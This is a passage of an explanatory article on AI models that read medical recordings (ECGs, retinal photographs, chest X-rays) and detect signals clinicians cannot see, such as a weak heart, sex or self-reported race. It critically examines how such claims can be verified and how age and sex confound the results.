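# AI detection of medical signals that no human can perceive or verify

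## What does it mean for an AI to detect something no clinician can see?

Computers have helped doctors read medical recordings for decades, mostly by doing faster what a trained person could already do. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, to find things in those recordings that trained people do not. These networks have identified a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, self-reported race from a chest X-ray, and a weakly pumping heart from a routine heart tracing. An imperceptible signal here means a pattern in a medical recording that a model can use but trained clinicians, reading the same recording unaided, cannot.

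A patient aged about 28 had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, that looked normal. A neural network flagged a low ejection fraction, the share of blood the left ventricle pumps out at each beat. Doctors checked with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound examination of the heart and the usual way to measure that share. The result was 50%, which they counted as normal. Five years later, the ECG had visibly changed, and a second echocardiogram gave 31%. *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the Electrocardiogram*, a 2021 review by Attia, Harmon and colleagues, describes the case. Two of the four authors helped invent the algorithm and may profit from it, and the case was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. At the time of the first ECG, the best available check contradicted the network, and nobody looking at the tracing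 could have told whether the network was wrong or had detected a developing disease.

Most of the research concerns three kinds of recording. A fundus photograph is a colour photograph of the back of the eye, showing the retina, its vessels and the optic disc. Eye doctors check it for diabetic damage and other eye disease. They can also typically tell the retina of a patient with severe high blood pressure from a normal one (Peng, 2018, *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision*), but they do not use it to estimate a blood pressure reading. A chest X-ray shows the lungs, heart and ribs, and radiologists check it for pneumonia, fluid, a collapsed lung, a tumour or an enlarged heart.

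An ECG usually lasts ten seconds and records from twelve viewpoints called leads. Cardiologists read the rhythm and certain named shapes. A raised ST segment (the stretch of line after the main spike) points to a heart attack in progress, and an altered T wave (the hump that follows) to abnormal potassium. Attia and colleagues note that only a large change alters a named feature enough to yield a diagnosis. In *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management*, Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues (2021) attribute this limit to the human reader, who matches isolated features against rules built up over a century and overlooks whatever fits no rule. They add that some conditions leave no trace in the ECG, so no network will find them either.

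### Training on borrowed labels

Each training example pairs a recording with a label, the correct answer for that example. Here the label comes from another test, a record or a later event, not from someone who read the recording. For example, an ECG can be paired with an echocardiogram that shows whether the ejection fraction is low. A twelve-lead ECG sampled 500 times a second for ten seconds contains 5,000 voltages per lead, or 60,000 in all. The network multiplies and combines these numbers in successive layers, using adjustable weights that start out random. Its output is a single number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the ejection fraction is low.

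A formula called the loss function then scores how far that number is from the label. The training program calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the loss, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this over many pairs until the loss stops falling. The weights then stay fixed, so the same ECG always gives the same output. A smartphone can do the arithmetic. Finally, the developers test the network on patients whose recordings were not used in training. Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, trained a network on 44,959 patients and tested it on 52,870 others. No one tells the network at any stage which part of the tracing matters. Older statistical programs used intervals and wave shapes that people had chosen beforehand, so they could not use anything else in the tracing.

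Whether a network can be shown to outperform clinicians depends partly on where its labels come from. Siontis and colleagues describe a network for naming 21 heart rhythms, with labels supplied by a committee of cardiologists. On 828 test ECGs, it matched the committee exactly in 80% of cases, significantly better than a single cardiologist. But wherever the network and committee disagree, the network is scored as wrong, even if the committee misread the tracing. Echocardiograms avoid this problem because they measure a weak heart by ultrasound, and those measurements can be used to train a network on ECGs even if no clinician can see the weakness in them.

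Such linked data may matter more than clever network design. EchoNext, a network that looks for structural heart disease in ECGs, learned from over 700,000 ECG–echocardiogram pairs from 230,000 patients, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection*. In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) matched the ECGs of a whole Swedish region, more than 440,000 tracings, to death certificates. Obermeyer told Scientific American that there was "nothing interesting" about the network they trained, a standard 64-layer design.

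### Measures of accuracy

A clinic needs a yes-or-no answer, so someone has to choose a threshold score above which the model flags a case. Sensitivity is the share of cases flagged, and specificity is the share of non-cases left unflagged. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

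A flagged patient will want to know something else, namely the positive predictive value: the share of flagged people who have the condition. This depends heavily on how common the condition is. Kinaszczuk, Morales-Lara and Garzon-Siatoya (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Preconception Cardiomyopathy Screening Among Women of Reproductive Age*, report on 100 women already booked for echocardiograms, 5% of whom had a weak heart. An ECG network had a positive predictive value of 33.3%, and 96.8% of the women it left unflagged were free of the condition. Those percentages fit six flagged women, two of them correctly, with three cases missed among the other 94. That makes a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of about 96%. It also makes 93 right answers out of 100, where a program that flagged nobody would have scored 95, which is why plain accuracy is a poor measure for uncommon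 conditions. An AI stethoscope in the same study had a positive predictive value of only 22.7% but missed no one, which fits 22 flags for five cases. (With five cases, all these figures are very rough.)

All of these measures need a reference standard, the test or event used to judge whether a model's output is right or wrong. It is usually the same source that supplied the training labels, so an error in that source can distort the training and then go undetected when the model is scored.

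### How weak cues add up

An ECG may look normal and still contain enough information to separate the sick from the healthy. Attia and colleagues suggest that a disease leaves many subtle changes across the ECG, each too small to alter a named feature.

Suppose a cue, say the exact slope of one wave, follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 among healthy people, and the same curve shifted upwards by d among patients. Pick one patient and one healthy person at random. The difference between their values also follows a bell curve, with mean d and standard deviation √2, because the two variances add. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

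AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For d = 0.2 the AUC is about 0.56, so a reader relying on that cue would do barely better than chance. A researcher would need about 400 people in each group just to show, by the usual statistical standards, that the cue differs between the groups.

If n such cues are independent, adding them together widens the gap between the two group averages to 0.2n but raises the standard deviation only to √n, so the sum separates the groups by d = 0.2√n. Twenty-five cues give d = 1 and an AUC of 0.76. A hundred give d = 2 and an AUC of about 0.92, even though none of them would be useful to a human reader on its own.

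This illustration is idealised, and its result depends mostly on the cues being independent. If every pair of cues had a correlation of 0.1, a hundred of them would reach only 0.67, and thousands more would hardly raise that. Real ECG cues surely overlap, since twelve leads record one heart. Obermeyer and colleagues found that networks given a single lead reached AUCs almost as high as the network given all twelve. Clinicians can also miss a signal that isn't made of many faint parts, sometimes because they have never learned to look for it. One of the patterns behind that team's predictions was easily visible once they had isolated it, and to their knowledge nobody had described it before.

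### Perceiving and verifying

Stories about AI catching what doctors missed often involve problems a clinician could have detected. Advisory Board's *A routine ED visit, a life-saving AI catch* (2026) describes a 45-year-old man whom a New York emergency department sent home with asthma medication in February 2025. EchoNext flagged his ECG, the hospital called him back about a week later, and an echocardiogram showed an ejection fraction of 10%. He eventually had a heart transplant. But his ECG was abnormal, and Roxana Mehran, president of the American College of Cardiology, says in The Star's *Doctors thought it was asthma AI flagged a serious heart problem* (2026) that a cardiologist in a quiet office would have asked for the echocardiogram. Prasad argues in *AI will beat your doctor but a NYTimes story and NatMed paper* that a breathless 45-year-old smoker needed a cardiac work-up anyway.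 The network seems to have made up for a busy department, which is valuable but only weak evidence that it detected a signal no clinician can see.

Better evidence comes from holding the human reading constant. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in Diagnosing Heart Failure* cites a network that predicted death within a year with an AUC of 0.85 among 45,285 patients whose ECGs doctors had judged normal. This still leaves some doubt, because networks can estimate age from an ECG, and age predicts death without any hidden disease. Pierre Elias, the cardiologist who led the EchoNext work and founded a company around it, told Physics World that after reading more than 10,000 ECGs he cannot see in an ECG what the model picks up.

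Even if clinicians cannot perceive the signal, they may be able to check the network's answer. How well they can do so depends mostly on what the network is predicting.

Some targets are facts already on record, such as a patient's sex or self-reported race. Attia and colleagues report an AUC of 0.97 for predicting sex from an ECG, scored against the medical record. Researchers can spot an error immediately, for any patient and with almost no effort, by comparing the prediction with the record, although the record may contain clerical errors. Self-reported race is a social category, so the patient's own answer is the standard and no biological test could overrule it. Clinicians rarely need these predictions. They are useful to researchers mainly because they are easy to check, and accurate ones show that the recordings contain more information than clinicians get from them.

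Other targets are conditions that another test can measure now, and ejection fraction is the main example. When a model flags a patient, doctors can order an independent examination, called a confirmatory test, which can expose a false alarm within days. Missed cases are harder to catch, because doctors seldom order an echocardiogram when the model hasn't flagged a patient and they don't suspect a problem themselves. Testing everyone is unrealistic. According to Advisory Board, Elias thinks an echocardiogram for every abnormal ECG would "probably bankrupt health care", and testing everyone would also include patients with normal ECGs.

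The tests used to confirm an AI's finding can disagree. *Diagnosis and treatment of new heart failure with reduced ejection fraction* (Harmon, Witt and colleagues, 2021) describes a 41-year-old man whose ECG showed only nonspecific abnormalities to human readers, while the network put the probability of a low ejection fraction at about 98%. His ejection fraction measured 41% on an echocardiogram and 34% on a magnetic resonance scan. The developers had originally defined "low" as 35% or less, so the network was wrong according to the echocardiogram and right according to the magnetic resonance scan. Some of the difference may be real change between the two scans. Either way, the man had heart failure and needed treatment, so the exact cutoff seems to matter little in his case.

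Researchers can confirm a prediction of a heart attack or sudden death only by waiting. The high-risk group that Obermeyer and colleagues identified, 2.2% of their Swedish test sample, had a sudden cardiac death rate of 7.0% a year. Roughly 93 in 100 people in that group therefore go a year without a sudden cardiac death, but a clinician cannot call any one of their warnings an error, because the network gave only a risk and most people at a 7% risk survive. Researchers can catch an error across a group, since about seventy of every thousand people assigned a 7% risk should die. That check takes a year and requires many events, which are often scarce. Peng's team at Google trained on data from 284,335 patients and had only a few hundred cardiovascular events among their examples. Treatment also makes predictions harder to check, because a defibrillator that prevents a death removes the evidence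 that the warning was right.

The records of such events are unreliable too. A death certificate may attribute a sudden death to the heart when a stroke caused it, and a network trained on certificates could learn to predict the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues tested for this in a Taiwanese hospital registry where staff had investigated each cardiac arrest. Their network distinguished future arrests caused by a disordered rhythm from controls with an AUC of 0.767. Reassuringly, the AUC for arrests with other causes was only 0.582, close to chance. Records can also miss dangerous rhythms. At the same predicted risk, American patients were six times as likely as Swedish ones to have a dangerous rhythm in their records, probably in part because American hospitals look for and document these rhythms more intensively. If a Swedish patient's dangerous rhythm went unrecorded because nobody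 was monitoring for it, a correct warning would count as a false alarm.

The case of the 28-year-old with the normal echocardiogram falls between detecting a condition that can be measured now and predicting a future event. Attia, Kapa and colleagues found that, among patients without ventricular dysfunction, those the network flagged had about four times the risk of developing it later as those it did not flag, so it is reasonable to call this case an early detection. But if any false alarm might eventually prove correct, no false alarm could count against the network. To make the claim testable, its developers would have to state beforehand how long to wait and how many flagged patients should develop the condition in that time.

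Finally, some outputs cannot be checked against any independent measure. The dashboard that Harmon and colleagues used also displays an "AI-ECG age". Developers train this kind of network on calendar age, and its estimates are off by some years. If it returns 55 for a 41-year-old man, his heart may have aged early or the network may be off by fourteen years, and no scan or blood test measures a heart's true age to settle it. Researchers can check whether people with a large gap between the two ages die sooner, and whether two tracings taken minutes apart give the same age. Failing either check would count heavily against the measure. If it passed both, the gap would be a useful marker of risk, but that would not show that 55 is correct for this man. His doctor could catch an error only if a second tracing gave a very different number.

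## What can a model read from a photograph of the retina?

Eye doctors have examined living retinas since the mid-1800s, but until recently they did not know that a fundus photograph could reveal the patient's sex. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks at Google to predict sex, age, smoking, blood pressure and several other facts from these photographs, and then to predict heart attacks and similar events directly. The study was published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018, and researchers still compare their results with it.

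### Google's experiment

The photographs came from two very different groups. UK Biobank, a British research project, supplied photographs of 48,101 volunteers, about nine in ten of them white and few of them diabetic. EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease, supplied photographs of 236,234 patients, most of them Hispanic, and its clinics used several makes of camera. The labels for blood pressure, body mass index and smoking came only from UK Biobank, while those for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, came only from EyePACS.

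The team tested the networks on 12,026 UK Biobank volunteers and 999 EyePACS patients who were not in the training data. The paper calls these two sets independent, but they came from the same two sources as the training data. The test was therefore not external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from places that supplied none of its training data.

The last column of this table shows how well someone could do without the photograph, either by tossing a coin (for sex and smoking) or by giving the group's average for every patient.

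| Target | Test patients | Network | Without the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | both groups | AUC 0.97 | AUC 0.50 |
| Age | UK Biobank | off by 3.26 years | off by 7.06 years |
| Age | EyePACS | off by 3.42 years | off by 8.48 years |
| Current smoking | UK Biobank | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.50 |
| Systolic blood pressure | UK Biobank | off by 11.35 mmHg | off by 14.57 mmHg |
| Diastolic blood pressure | UK Biobank | off by 6.42 mmHg | off by 7.83 mmHg |
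| Body mass index | UK Biobank | off by 3.29 | off by 3.62 |
| HbA1c | EyePACS | off by 1.39 points | off by 1.67 points |

The network predicted sex and age much better than the other traits. Its average error for systolic blood pressure was 11.23 mmHg according to the paper's abstract and 11.35 according to its results, only about a fifth lower than the error from guessing 137 for everybody. The predictions also levelled off above roughly 150 mmHg, so the network underestimated blood pressure in the people who most need attention for it. For HbA1c and body mass index, it did little better than guessing the average.

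The 71% figure for smoking is an AUC, so it refers to pairs of one smoker and one non-smoker. Peng, announcing the study for Google, wrote that the algorithm could tell a smoker's retina from a non-smoker's 71% of the time, which is easy to misread as the share of individuals the network classified correctly.

To find where the information lay, the team made saliency maps, overlays showing which parts of the photograph most influenced the model's output. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps for each prediction, without knowing which prediction a map belonged to, and ticked the features it highlighted. They ticked blood vessels in 98% of the maps for systolic pressure, 95% for age and 91% for smoking. In the maps for sex, they ticked the optic disc in 78% and the vessels in 71%. The maps for body mass index were almost all nonspecific, for example highlighting the whole picture evenly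 or a ring around its edge.

Peng's claim that these maps had opened the "black box" seems too strong. The team drew them from separate, smaller and less accurate networks, so they do not describe the networks that produced the headline results. Oddly, the ophthalmologists also found vessels highlighted in only 29% of the diastolic maps. Systolic and diastolic pressure are the high and low points of the same pressure in the same vessels, and the network predicted them about equally well, accounting for 36% of the variation between people in systolic pressure and 32% in diastolic (R²). For sex, even a perfect saliency map would only have pointed to the optic disc, without showing what about the disc differs between men and women.

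### Sex prediction in other clinics

Other teams have repeated the sex result. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, got the same AUC of 0.97 from just 3,000 people in the Qatar Biobank, using four photographs of each person. But one facility took all the photographs with one type of camera, so they varied less than photographs from ordinary clinics do.

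In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network on about 174,000 UK Biobank photographs. They were clinicians who wrote no code and used a Google product to select and tune the network. It correctly identified sex in 86.5% of later UK Biobank images (AUC 0.93) and in 78.6% of 252 patients from Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital in London. Labelling every Moorfields patient a woman would have been correct 54% of the time.

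Almost all of that drop came from eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The network was right for 69.4% of those patients and 85.4% of the others, so the change of hospital by itself seems to have reduced accuracy very little. This is some evidence that the network had learned features of eyes rather than peculiarities of the UK Biobank data, although Topcon made the cameras in both places and a few patients may have been in both datasets. Korot and colleagues conclude that the fovea matters for telling sex. They may well be right, but eyes with a damaged fovea often have damage elsewhere, which could also have caused errors in a network trained mostly on healthy volunteers.

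Two smaller results from the same study bear on whether the signal is imperceptible. Retina specialists had set aside 714 UK Biobank photographs as too poor to grade, and the network still got 77.0% of them right. And in one test image the participant's reported sex differed from their genetic sex. The network's answer, which the researchers had to score as an error, matched the genes. (It is a single case, and an accident would look the same.)

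Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, predicted sex with an AUC of only 0.80 in Bern. They had trained their network from the start on the hospital's own patients, with every kind of eye disease, image quality and field of view. The lower score is therefore more likely to mean that such photographs contain less information about sex, or that about 100,000 training images were too few, than that the network did worse outside its training population. The team also sorted 260 predictions by hand, according to whether the optic disc and macula (the central area around the fovea) were clearly visible. The network was right for 145 of 206 images (70%) when they were, and for 25 of 54 (46%), about chance, when they were not.

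The Bern network's age estimates were off by 6.3 years, about twice Google's error, but the Bern patients' ages varied far more, so this comparison is misleading too. If those ages roughly followed a bell curve, guessing the average age for every patient would have been off by about 17 years, so relative to guessing, the Bern network did slightly better than Google's.

Several anatomical differences may explain the sex signal. Munk and colleagues cite reports that the fovea and the thickness of the retina differ between men and women. Korot and colleagues cite a Japanese team that measured features such as the angles of the retinal vessels and reached an AUC of 0.78 from 111 photographs. People can therefore measure part of the signal once they know what to measure. Researchers have since taught ophthalmologists to tell sex from photographs, with some success. There is no agreed explanation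 for the gap between 0.78 and 0.97, though the two figures come from very different groups of patients.

### What the image adds to age and sex

The medical promise of the Google study lay in its last result, from a network trained to predict a major cardiac event within five years. Only UK Biobank had followed its participants, who were fairly healthy, so the team had just 631 events. The results table lists 105 of them among test participants with no earlier event. The network reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator.

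That looks impressive for a single photograph. But older people have more heart attacks than younger ones, men have more than women of the same age, and a network can estimate both age and sex from the retina. It could therefore predict heart attacks fairly well while detecting nothing about the state of anyone's arteries. Poplin and colleagues give figures that allow a rough check:

| Information used | AUC for a cardiac event within five years |
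|---|---|
| Sex | 0.57 |
| Age | 0.66 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 |
| Photograph | 0.70 |
| Age, sex, systolic pressure, body mass index and smoking | 0.72 |
| The same five plus the photograph | 0.73 |
| SCORE | 0.72 |
| SCORE plus the photograph | 0.72 |

The table has no row for age and sex together, but the formula for combining weak cues gives an estimate. The AUC of 0.66 for age corresponds to a separation of d = 0.58 between the people who had an event and those who did not, and the AUC of 0.57 for sex corresponds to d = 0.25. If the two cues are independent, together they give d = √(0.58² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.63, which is an AUC of about 0.67. The photograph's AUC is 0.03 higher than this estimate, but its uncertainty range is 0.65 to 0.74.

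The lower rows matter more for a patient whose basic facts are already in the file. Adding the photograph to five simple facts raised the AUC by 0.01, and adding it to SCORE left the AUC unchanged to two decimal places. The study had too few events to detect a small benefit, so the photograph may still add a little, but these results give very little reason to think it adds much.

Supporters reply that a photograph is quick and painless, while risk calculators need a blood sample for cholesterol. Poplin and colleagues cite an American registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had all the data for a ten-year risk score, mostly because cholesterol was missing. That is a fair point about calculators, but the five facts in the table need no blood either. A nurse with a cuff and a set of scales can collect them in a few minutes, and they did slightly better than the photograph. Peng compared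 the network with calculators that require a blood draw, but UK Biobank had not yet released cholesterol measurements, so the study presumably ran SCORE without them. A calculator with real cholesterol values might have widened the gap.

Gerrits and colleagues used a cleaner test to show that a network that appeared to predict testosterone from the retina had been predicting sex. The network accounted for 54% of the variation in testosterone between people. When they trained it on women only and on men only, so that recognising sex could no longer help, the figure fell to 3% among women and 4% among men. A mixed group half the original size still gave 48%, so the smaller sample explained little of the drop.

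In the same test, the network accounted for 44% of the variation in systolic blood pressure among women and 19% among men, compared with 29% in the half-size mixed group. The retina therefore does seem to carry information about blood pressure that isn't just sex. Age is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the network accounted for only 4% of the variation among test patients over 50, the people for whom a risk estimate matters most. The network could barely predict cholesterol at any step, accounting for at most 5% of the variation, though some participants were taking drugs that lower it.

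*Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images* (Syed, Trucco and colleagues, 2025), a Scottish study, had the cardiovascular events that Google's lacked. It used screening photographs of people with type 2 diabetes, and 288 of the 1,241 test patients had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease within ten years. The retinal network and the Pooled Cohort Equations, an American risk calculator, both had an AUC of 0.697. Their risk estimates were strongly but not perfectly correlated (0.66). Among patients with the same calculated risk and the same genetic risk, each extra percentage point of retinal risk was associated with about a 3% higher rate of events.

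This is probably the best evidence here that a photograph adds something. It doesn't settle the question about age, because adjusting for a risk score is not the same as adjusting for age. If the American calculator gives age too little weight for Scottish patients with diabetes, a network that estimates age from the retina would appear to add new information when it was only correcting that error. Syed and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.728 by combining all three sources, but one of them is a genetic score, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the photograph.

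### Retinal risk scores in 2026

Companies have turned the idea into products. Reti-CVD, from the South Korean company Mediwhale, sorts patients into low, moderate and high cardiovascular risk from retinal photographs. Because there were too few cardiac events to learn from, its developers trained the underlying network on photographs paired with CT scans that measure calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of the disease that leads to heart attacks. According to the 2024 review *Prognostic potentials of AI in ophthalmology*, the early version detected the presence of calcium with an AUC of 0.742. Rho, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)*, point out that the approach relies on two successive inferences, from photograph to calcium and from calcium to heart attack, and that either can fail in a new population.

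The company's European materials give the product's accuracy as a C-index of about 0.75. (The C-index is a version of the AUC for studies that follow people over time.) That matches the figure in Lee, Rim and colleagues (2023). *Pivotal trial of a deep-learning-based retinal biomarker (Reti-CVD)* was, despite its title, an observational study at one Korean centre, with 1,106 participants, of whom 33 had an event.

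A much larger analysis found a lower C-index. Thakur, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Retinal AI risk stratification and cardiovascular event yield across QRISK3 categories*, applied the product to 49,611 UK Biobank participants, 3,472 of whom had a cardiovascular event within ten years. The retinal score's C-index was 0.64, against 0.65 for QRISK3, the calculator that British doctors use. The retinal score's C-indices in the two analyses aren't strictly comparable, because it is easier to rank people whose risks differ widely. The retinal score's high-risk group contained 37% of participants and accounted for 59% of the events. With QRISK3, 33% of participants were above the 10% risk at which British guidance recommends offering a statin, and they accounted for 58% of the events.

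Analyses of UK Biobank data disagree about whether the retinal photograph would change anyone's treatment. According to Rho and colleagues, *Validation of a deep-learning-based retinal biomarker (Reti-CVD)* (Tseng, Rim and colleagues, 2023) found that people with a borderline QRISK3 result and a high retinal score had an actual risk above 10%, enough to justify a statin. Thakur and colleagues found that the same kind of patient had a risk of 9.8%, just below that threshold. Tseng's team had chosen its cut-offs using the UK Biobank data, which tends to make results look better, whereas Thakur's team took its cut-offs from the Korean study. Thakur and colleagues also identified 8,215 people who were high-risk by the retinal score but not by QRISK3. Their actual risk was 7.7%, so most of them would not have qualified for treatment.

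The retinal score picked out higher-risk people within every QRISK3 band, by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points. But the lowest band includes everyone from almost no risk up to 7.5%, and its high scorers may simply be older. Tseng's study handles this better because it adjusted for the QRISK3 value itself. It still found a 41% higher rate of events with a higher retinal risk group, though the score only modestly improved the ranking of patients. The Thakur analysis describes the added clinical value as modest, even though four of its seven researchers work for Mediwhale.

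Outsiders can do little to find out what the product responds to. *Waist Circumference Modifies the Association Between a Deep Learning-Derived Retinal Biomarker* describes it as analysing the width and twisting of retinal vessels, but Rho and colleagues say it learns from the whole image and makes no explicit vessel measurements. Readers cannot check which description is right because the design and weights are proprietary.

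Retinal foundation models are a newer approach. Developers first train a general-purpose network on a large collection of photographs, then adapt it to particular diseases, including cardiovascular ones. Rho and colleagues see these models as a sign that the field is maturing quickly. A stronger network should extract more information from each photograph, but it should also estimate age and sex more accurately. A higher AUC from one of these models would therefore need the same comparison with age and sex before it counted as evidence about arteries.

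Researchers have begun to test such systems on newly recruited patients instead of old photographs. CLAiR, from the company Toku, had its first prospective American evaluation at ten eye-care and primary-care sites, and 94% of the images were usable, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CLAiR System* (2026). But the study judged CLAiR against a risk score that staff calculated at the same visit from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, and did not follow patients to see who had a heart attack. A network that estimated age and sex well and detected little else could do respectably on such a test, and the test could not show that any network was better than the risk score. The American College of Cardiology's *With Help from AI, Eye Images Offer Window into Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) reports that Toku paid for the study and that the system is not meant for people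 with advanced eye disease. That restriction seems sensible, given that foveal disease made sex prediction less accurate at Moorfields.

Regulators have let some of these products onto the market. South Korea has authorised Reti-CVD under the name DrNoon for CVD. Mediwhale says it also has European certification, but Rho and colleagues could not find the certificate number in the public European database. They also found no clearance for Reti-CVD from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of July 2026. CLAiR obtained its European and British marks in February 2024, according to OT's *Toku gains CE and UKCA marks for retinal image analysis technology* (2024). In the United States it has the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation, which is not a clearance, and Toku intends to use the ten-site study to apply for clearance. AJMC (2023) reported that the company planned to launch in the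 United States by mid-2025. Rho and colleagues found no randomised trial of Reti-CVD, so nobody yet knows whether patients have fewer heart attacks when their doctors act on its score.

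## How can a model infer race from a chest X-ray, and why does it matter?

A network that predicts heart attacks from a retinal image may mostly be estimating the patient's age and sex, which a doctor already knows. Networks can also infer self-reported race from a chest X-ray. Researchers find this more worrying because hospitals already treat racial groups unequally, and a network trained on hospital records could continue that unequal treatment without anyone noticing.

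Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues reported the main experiments in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). They point out that people vary more genetically within races than between them, so there was no obvious reason to expect a chest X-ray to reveal a patient's self-reported race.

### Predicting race from scans

The team used three large collections of chest X-rays, covering about 209,000 patients: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. Black patients made up 5% of the Stanford collection and 47% of Emory's. The researchers left out Hispanic patients, because the hospitals recorded them differently, and groups too small to analyse, such as Native Americans. They trained standard neural networks to classify the remaining patients as Asian, Black or White.

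The networks separated each group from the other two with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collection. The team then ran each network on the other two collections as external validation, and the AUCs were still 0.91 to 0.98. A network that relied on one hospital's practices should have done much worse on the other collections.

Networks could also infer race from other kinds of scan, although they only had to tell Black patients from White ones. The AUC was 0.96 on chest CT scans, falling to 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from two other sources. It was about 0.91 for neck X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms. For hand X-rays, one of the paper's tables gives 0.87 and another gives 0.91.

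Gichoya and colleagues base their claim that radiologists can't infer race from chest X-rays on a widely held belief in the profession. A later study tested the claim on a small scale. According to AuntMinnie's *Vision-language model exhibits bias reading chest x-rays*, three radiologists judged sex, age and race from 480 of the Boston images, and a model did better than they did on age and race.

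Unlike race, a patient's sex is often apparent to radiologists on a chest X-ray because breast tissue shows. Ridley reports in *AI can predict patient demographics from chest x-rays* that a network trained on over 55,000 images was nearly perfect at identifying sex, but it was doing faster what people can already do.

### Explanations that fell short

Gichoya and colleagues next looked for an ordinary explanation for the result. Racial groups differ on average in body size and in rates of certain diseases, and a network might have detected either. To check, the team used simple statistical models to predict race from recorded body size and disease, without the image.

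| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.61 at best |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.65 at best |
| Chest X-ray | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The table shows that the recorded facts, such as body mass index, do not explain the result, but the anatomy behind them might. Two people with the same index can have very different shoulders, ribs and fat, all of which an X-ray records.

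The subgroup results are stronger evidence. The AUCs were still 0.91 to 0.95 on X-rays with no disease finding, and 0.92 to 0.99 within separate bands of body mass index. A network can't be getting race from disease if it does just as well on people with no visible disease. However, a network trained on Boston data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Equalising a dataset usually means removing patients, so a smaller training set may account for much of the drop.

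Bone density was another candidate, since earlier research had found it to be higher on average in Black patients than in White patients. Bones are the brightest parts of an X-ray, so the team capped the brightness of every pixel at 60% and trained again. The AUCs for identifying Black patients were 0.96 in Boston and about 0.94 at Stanford. Gichoya and colleagues admit they could not check how much bone was still visible, and capping the brightest pixels would not remove the shape of a rib.

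The team also tested where in the image the signal was. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports the results for distinguishing White patients from all others. The researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blacking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, which makes it unlikely that the network depended on a marker such as the letters technicians place in a corner. Training on one square alone gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 for the top row, about 0.81 for the middle row and between 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row. The published paper says one ninth of the image was in most cases almost as good as the whole, which is fair for the top row but overstates the results for the other two.

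This is roughly what one would expect if the model uses many weak, overlapping cues. Losing a few reduces its accuracy only slightly, because the rest carry much the same information.

### What filtering removed

An image can be written as a sum of striped patterns with stripes of different widths. The broad stripes, or low spatial frequencies, carry gradual changes such as the dark area of a lung against the pale area of the heart. The fine stripes, or high frequencies, carry edges and texture. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern. Banerjee and colleagues set some of those strengths to zero, reversed the transform to produce altered images, and trained and tested networks on them.

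A low-pass filter blurs an X-ray by keeping only its broad patterns. The networks predicted race well from these images until the team had removed so much that the X-ray also looked badly degraded to people. A high-pass filter keeps only the fine patterns. The networks could still predict race from these images long after the filtering had removed any anatomy people could see, and the radiologists on the team could not tell that some of the images were X-rays.

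This surprised the researchers partly because they had expected filtering to show where the signal was. A high-pass filter should have removed the signal if it was in the overall shape of the chest, and a low-pass filter should have removed it if it was in fine texture. But a network could learn to predict race from either the blurred or the fine-grained images, even though the two may share no frequencies.

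The high-pass result may be a little less strange than it looks, because removing the broad patterns leaves small differences around a uniform grey. A person sees a blank image, but the pixel values can still preserve the edges of ribs, and a network can amplify those differences. The result does show that people can't reliably judge by eye what an image contains.

The networks could also infer race from shrunken images. The AUC was above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels and still better than chance at 4 by 4, when the image was only sixteen grey pixels. It fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 for noisy images and between 0.64 and 0.72 for blurred ones. But in those tests the team altered only the test images, so the networks had not been trained on noisy or blurred images.

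### Cues from the X-ray machine

Gichoya and colleagues ended without an explanation. Later researchers have looked harder at how hospitals take the pictures.

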